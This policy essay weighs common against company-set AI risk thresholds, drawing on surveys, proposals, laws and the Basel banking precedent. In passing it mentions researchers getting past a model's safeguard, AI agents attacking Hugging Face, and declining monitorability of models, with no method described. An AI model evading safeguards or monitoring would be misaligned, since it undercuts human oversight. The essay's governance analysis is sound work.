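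A log of changes to a framework's text can't show whether the people who carry it out have changed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Outside approval of changes to a level could help with the question of motive, because the approver could see confidential test results before a change took effect. Anthropic has taken a small step towards this. Under version 3.2 of its policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This is much less power than being able to block a change to a level.

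Approval would mean little unless the approver could refuse a change and publish its reasons. The approver should also publish how many changes it considered and how many it refused or sent back. If it accepted every change, it might be too lenient, or the company might have proposed only sensible ones, so readers would still need to see some of the changes to judge which was true.

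## Should the levels be common or set by each organisation?

An outsider who approves changes to a developer's levels can stop the developer from loosening them, but can't tighten levels that were lax from the start. Tightening those would take a common level, which someone sets for several developers at once. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all asked for common standards of some kind, though they disagreed about who should set them and whether the law should enforce them. A common level could replace the companies' own levels or serve as a floor, with each company free to set a stricter level.

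### The case for common levels

Without a shared standard, companies and governments have to argue about each case from scratch. The South African news site TechCentral describes an example from June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The US commerce secretary then put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch, and Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide. Anthropic objected that less capable rival models could do the same. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. If both sides had agreed on a test and a level beforehand, they could at least have argued about the test result.

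Even if each company set its own level, they could all run the same test on their models and publish the results, much as universities accept the same exam but require different marks. People could then compare the models, and one auditor could check them all. A common test wouldn't help, though, if the laxest company set its level too low.

Anterola and colleagues think common levels would also reduce the pressure on careful developers to match lax ones. For example, suppose two developers each earn 100 with lax controls. Strict controls cost 5, and a developer that adopts them alone also loses 20 in sales to its rival.

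| | Rival is lax | Rival is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is lax | 100 | 120 |
| Developer is strict | 75 | 95 |

Each of the two developers earns more by being lax, whatever the other does. Being strict alone costs a developer 25, but a rule that binds both costs each only 5. OpenAI complained of this problem on 30 November 2026, saying that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, and that its pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

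Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also improve safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks people who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators. But Mowshowitz objects that a company trying to lead on safety by building the most advanced models also encourages others to build them faster. He adds that the evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised. Amodei doesn't expect the race to be enough, since he wants the rules to become law.

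The last argument is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Most of the people whom a pandemic or a large cyberattack would harm have no say in a company's safety committee. Koessler and colleagues gave this as a reason for regulators to set the limit. But a government may use its power for other purposes. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could turn export controls "against any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient". A published common level would limit this only if the government had to follow it too. TechCentral points out that the plan for a standards body would leave the export-control powers unchanged.

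### The case for internal levels

A developer's staff usually know its models better than anyone else, because they have seen the training, the failed tests and the unreleased versions. This is a good reason to involve them in judging which capability level a model has reached, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much harm is tolerable, since knowing a model well doesn't settle how many deaths to accept. Outsiders can also learn a great deal about a model if they get enough access.

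A company can also revise its levels faster than a legislature can, which matters when a test goes out of date within a year, as Cybench did. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants common standards, but The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) quotes him as wanting certification that is proportionate to the risk and "can quickly change depending on where the technology goes". Lawmakers could allow for such changes by writing only the duty into law and letting a technical body choose the tests. Fast revision is also risky, because companies have loosened some commitments shortly before they would have mattered.

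Common levels may also fit some products badly. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs are too high for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use (*AI leaders beg*, Ya Libnan, 2026, reprinted from Axios).

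A common *capability* level needn't burden those businesses much, because a model without the dangerous capability doesn't reach the level. The cost comes from proving that the model lacks it. A cheap first test could clear most small models, leaving only a few that need a full assessment. Exempting small companies altogether would be simpler but riskier. According to the Axios article, safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain.

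A bad common measure could do more harm than a bad internal one. If every developer used the same faulty test, they could all miss the same danger. If they used different tests, one developer might notice it. But the others would benefit only if that developer warned them and they acted on the warning, so using different tests would need to be combined with shared reporting.

The worry that incumbents would write common levels to suit themselves is harder to answer, because most of the companies that know enough to write good levels would also have to meet them. An independent majority on the board that sets the levels would help, as would publishing the evidence for each level so that a small developer could show that a requirement added cost without reducing risk.

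### A floor with stricter levels above it

Anterola and colleagues favour a compromise in which every developer must meet a common floor, measured by a shared procedure, but may set stricter levels of its own. Under their cyber floor, developers must apply controls once a model completes a simulated 32-stage attack. A more cautious developer could apply the same controls at 20 stages. Amodei similarly wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

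A common floor that companies can exceed seems better than either alternative, since it limits how lax a company can be without stopping others from being more careful. But a floor that every company will accept may be so low that it changes nothing. A company with stricter levels may also relax them to the floor and still claim full compliance.

It also isn't always clear which of two levels is stricter. OpenAI's High cyber level and Google DeepMind's cyber level measure different things, so each might cover some models that the other misses. This wouldn't matter if every model that reaches the floor had to have at least the controls required there, regardless of the company's own levels. Companies could then define additional levels however they liked.

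A company may end up with one document to comply with the law and another to guide its real decisions. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has already done this, by writing a separate compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that wants to do more than the law requires might reasonably keep its extra promises out of a document that regulators can enforce, so having two documents isn't necessarily evasion. But readers then have to check which document contains a given promise.

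### What experts thought in 2024

The best evidence on expert opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published at Oxford in August 2025. The researchers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it, and 166 of these 379 experts took part. In September and October 2024, the participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey.

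The table shows the average ratings for who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies, for instance with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

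Having companies alone set thresholds was the least popular of all 98 statements, although that is roughly how thresholds are set today. The experts were neutral about having governments set outer bounds and companies set their own thresholds within them, which is close to a common floor. They may have objected more to who would set the bounds than to the arrangement itself. None of the five options was a floor set by a panel, so the survey can't settle this.

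The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They also wanted thresholds to be the same across countries (1.14). They agreed less strongly that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least given as numerical ranges (0.62), and about a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed with this.

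Private-sector participants differed from the rest on some questions that bear on common levels. They agreed less strongly that companies should notify an independent public body when they exceed a capability threshold (an average of 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else). They slightly disagreed that companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others agreed (0.70). Only about a fifth of the participants worked in the private sector, so their averages come from few people.

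Some of these answers might be different two years later, since the survey took place long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Schuett and colleagues also point out that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. Popularity among experts isn't evidence that a panel would set better levels than a regulator would. A panel of people with opposed interests might agree only on wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

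### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis made the most detailed proposal for a common body. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded, government-supervised organisation that oversees US brokers. The body would test the most advanced models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Most of its board members would be independent technical experts. At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would be able to offer a model in the United States only if it had passed them. Startups and academic systems would be exempt.

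The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, and Hassabis wanted the body to begin work before the end of the year. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg then reportedly advised President Trump against it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a body with Anthropic and Google.

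Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group in late 2026 or early 2027 as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In October Hassabis still said that the world would eventually need an international standards body. The companies seem not to have announced a launch by the start of December, so the authority apparently remains a plan.

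Its powers were also undecided. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report by 李, says the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out promises they had already made. The planners hadn't agreed on whether it should test models itself, because a US government centre already does some of that work. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first assessments, but might include them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would make it harder for such competitors to help set the standards.

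Brokers can't ignore FINRA, but if the authority were voluntary and had no government oversight, a developer could presumably leave when it disliked a result. TechCentral cites Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, who thinks international standards bodies in finance succeeded because ignoring them had serious consequences. If companies can choose whether to comply, he argues, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

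### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November OpenAI and Amodei each published a proposal. OpenAI wants shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before exceeding a limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. OpenAI would measure capability with perplexity and other evaluations. It wants monitorability to be the main condition for the first limit, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

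Monitorability is a sensible choice, since a company that can't tell what its model is doing can't be very sure that its other controls work. But OpenAI doesn't give a value for the first limit, which is a required degree of monitorability, or name a body to decide whether a company has reached it. It also accepts that applying the standards will always take some judgement. Two companies could therefore support the proposal while expecting very different limits.

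Amodei wants legislation, with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models, including those they train or use only internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
5. The government can block training or deployment if a model exceeds certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

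The fifth element is closest to a common capability level with controls attached. The fourth uses a number, but it is a length of time that would apply without a precise estimate of a model's danger. A voluntary level can be much weaker than the one its author wants for everybody. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic will try a waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one it proposes for the law. If it chose to wait longer, only Anthropic would be delayed while its rivals kept working, as in the example of the two developers.

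On 18 November California's governor released recommendations from a group of experts that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. In the same month six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a declaration that commits them to "common technical standards". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta hadn't signed it, and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it.

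### Critics who want more

Some critics think common levels would permit too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" instead of slowing it down, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

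A ban still needs a capability level, because someone has to decide which models are too powerful. But under a ban, once a model reaches that level, no safeguard would be good enough to let the company continue. Schuett and colleagues call this threshold a "red line", and their experts supported it about as much as ordinary capability thresholds (1.01 and 1.13). The dispute between Casar and Amodei is therefore mostly about whether any control could make such a model safe enough.

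Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but doubts that audits and risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. He can't see how to specify a risk report that such a company would find difficult to game. Common levels would help with this only if the auditor ran the test, because a company that did its own testing could test weakly and report that its model was below a common level, just as it could with a level it had set itself.

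Any US law would also have to get past the White House. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump may still be unreceptive to a bill.

### What the law fixes already

Existing laws on frontier models mostly require developers to have levels but let them choose their own. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

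| | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | What counts as catastrophic harm; a duty to publish a framework and follow it; 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The capability levels, the tests and the controls |
| New York, RAISE Act | A similar duty to publish a framework; 72 hours to report an incident | Much the same |
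| EU code of practice | Four risks to cover; measurable levels stated in terms of capabilities; a safety margin; 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm | Where each level lies, and how large the margin is |

The European code goes furthest towards common levels. It covers four risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it normally expects a company to define at least one level that its model hasn't yet reached. A signatory therefore can't drop a whole category as easily as OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. But companies still choose where to set each level. One could set its cyber level at a model that can break into small businesses and another at a model that can shut down a power grid, and both levels could be measurable.

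SB 53 gives companies even more freedom. It requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but doesn't limit how high those thresholds can be. A company must also publish its reasons when it makes a material change to its framework. California can therefore punish a company for breaking its own rules, but not for choosing weak ones, unless they break some other law. The recommendations of 18 November are meant to close this gap.

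US Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark for cyberattacks. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the test than it would be with a public benchmark. But outside researchers, who have found faulty questions in other tests, couldn't check this one, so the government would need cleared experts to do so.

Companies can also face lawsuits whether or not they have met any level. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that the state cites the Hugging Face attack among its claims. Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability even for companies that comply with new safety laws. Without it, a company would have little legal reason to exceed the common floor,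 even if it knew the floor was too low for its model.

### When banks calculated their own risk

Bank regulators have already tried letting large banks measure the risk that determines their own safety requirements. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses, and they require more capital for riskier loans. The Basel II rules, which the Basel Committee of central banks and supervisors agreed in 2004, allowed a bank to seek permission to estimate the risk with its own models instead of using standard risk weights.

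*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks as they moved their loans in stages from standard risk weights to the banks' own models. This made an unusually good test, because the researchers could compare loans under the two systems at the same time. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the paper estimated that five to ten more loans in every 1,000 defaulted than predicted (0.5 to 1 percentage points).

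The banks also charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk. This suggests that they knew the loans were risky and that the low estimates weren't simply the result of bad models. The arrangement also favoured large banks, because most smaller ones couldn't afford to build the models. So internal standards don't necessarily protect small firms from incumbents.

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard method. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans, which count as €80 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard method and €40 billion under the bank's own model. The floor is 72.5% of €80 billion, or €58 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs €4.64 billion, instead of the €3.2 billion it would need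 under its own model alone. The bank still benefits from using its model, because it would need €6.4 billion under the standard method.

An AI regulator could copy this. Say a developer finds that its model completes a simulated attack in 10% of runs, but an outside tester using the standard procedure gets 40%. With a floor of 72.5% of the tester's result, the developer would have to use at least 29% in its decisions. If controls were required at 25%, the developer would have to apply them despite its own result.

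The comparison has limits. Loans default often enough for researchers to count the defaults and show that the banks' estimates were too low. No such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics, so an AI developer could underestimate that risk for years without anyone being able to prove it. An output floor is also a percentage of a standard estimate. A cyber simulation might provide such an estimate, but none exists for biological weapons. And a bank can increase its capital gradually as its risk rises, while some AI controls, such as withholding a model's weights, are all or nothing.

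The banking evidence is still relevant to the incentive to underestimate risk. AI developers, like banks, save money when their risk estimates are low. Banks acted on that incentive even though supervisors had to approve their models and could later compare the predictions with actual defaults. AI developers face less of both kinds of checking, so there is little reason to expect them to estimate risk more honestly on their own. Some developers have acted cautiously despite the incentive, but a common rule has to work for developers that won't.

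### What to standardise first

The easiest first step is to agree on definitions, because that doesn't require new science. Companies now use different baselines to measure how much a model helps, but they could keep their own levels and still report results against a common baseline. They could also agree on what counts as a release, a novice and a successful attack.

Common reporting could follow almost immediately. Each company would use the same form to state which version of the model it tested, how many runs it did, which safeguards were off and whether it thinks the model has reached a level. Governments could also bring their incident deadlines closer together. A company that has to report the same event within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California gains nothing from the longer deadline.

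Test procedures are worth standardising where an outside body can build and renew the tests. Cyber is the best candidate, since the UK's AI Security Institute has already run several models through the same simulated network. In biology, shared laboratory trials are more important than a shared set of test questions. A trial is slow and expensive for one company to repeat, but several companies could pay for it together and include all their models.

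Common numbers should mostly be set last. A common cyber floor based on completing a simulated attack seems reasonable now, if the body that sets it also sets a date for reviewing it. A common uplift limit for biological weapons would be mostly a guess, and it would be hard to change once laws and contracts referred to it, even if it was a bad one. Until there is better evidence, regulators could require each company to publish its own number and its reasons before testing. Regulators could also compare those numbers to see where companies disagree about how much risk to accept.
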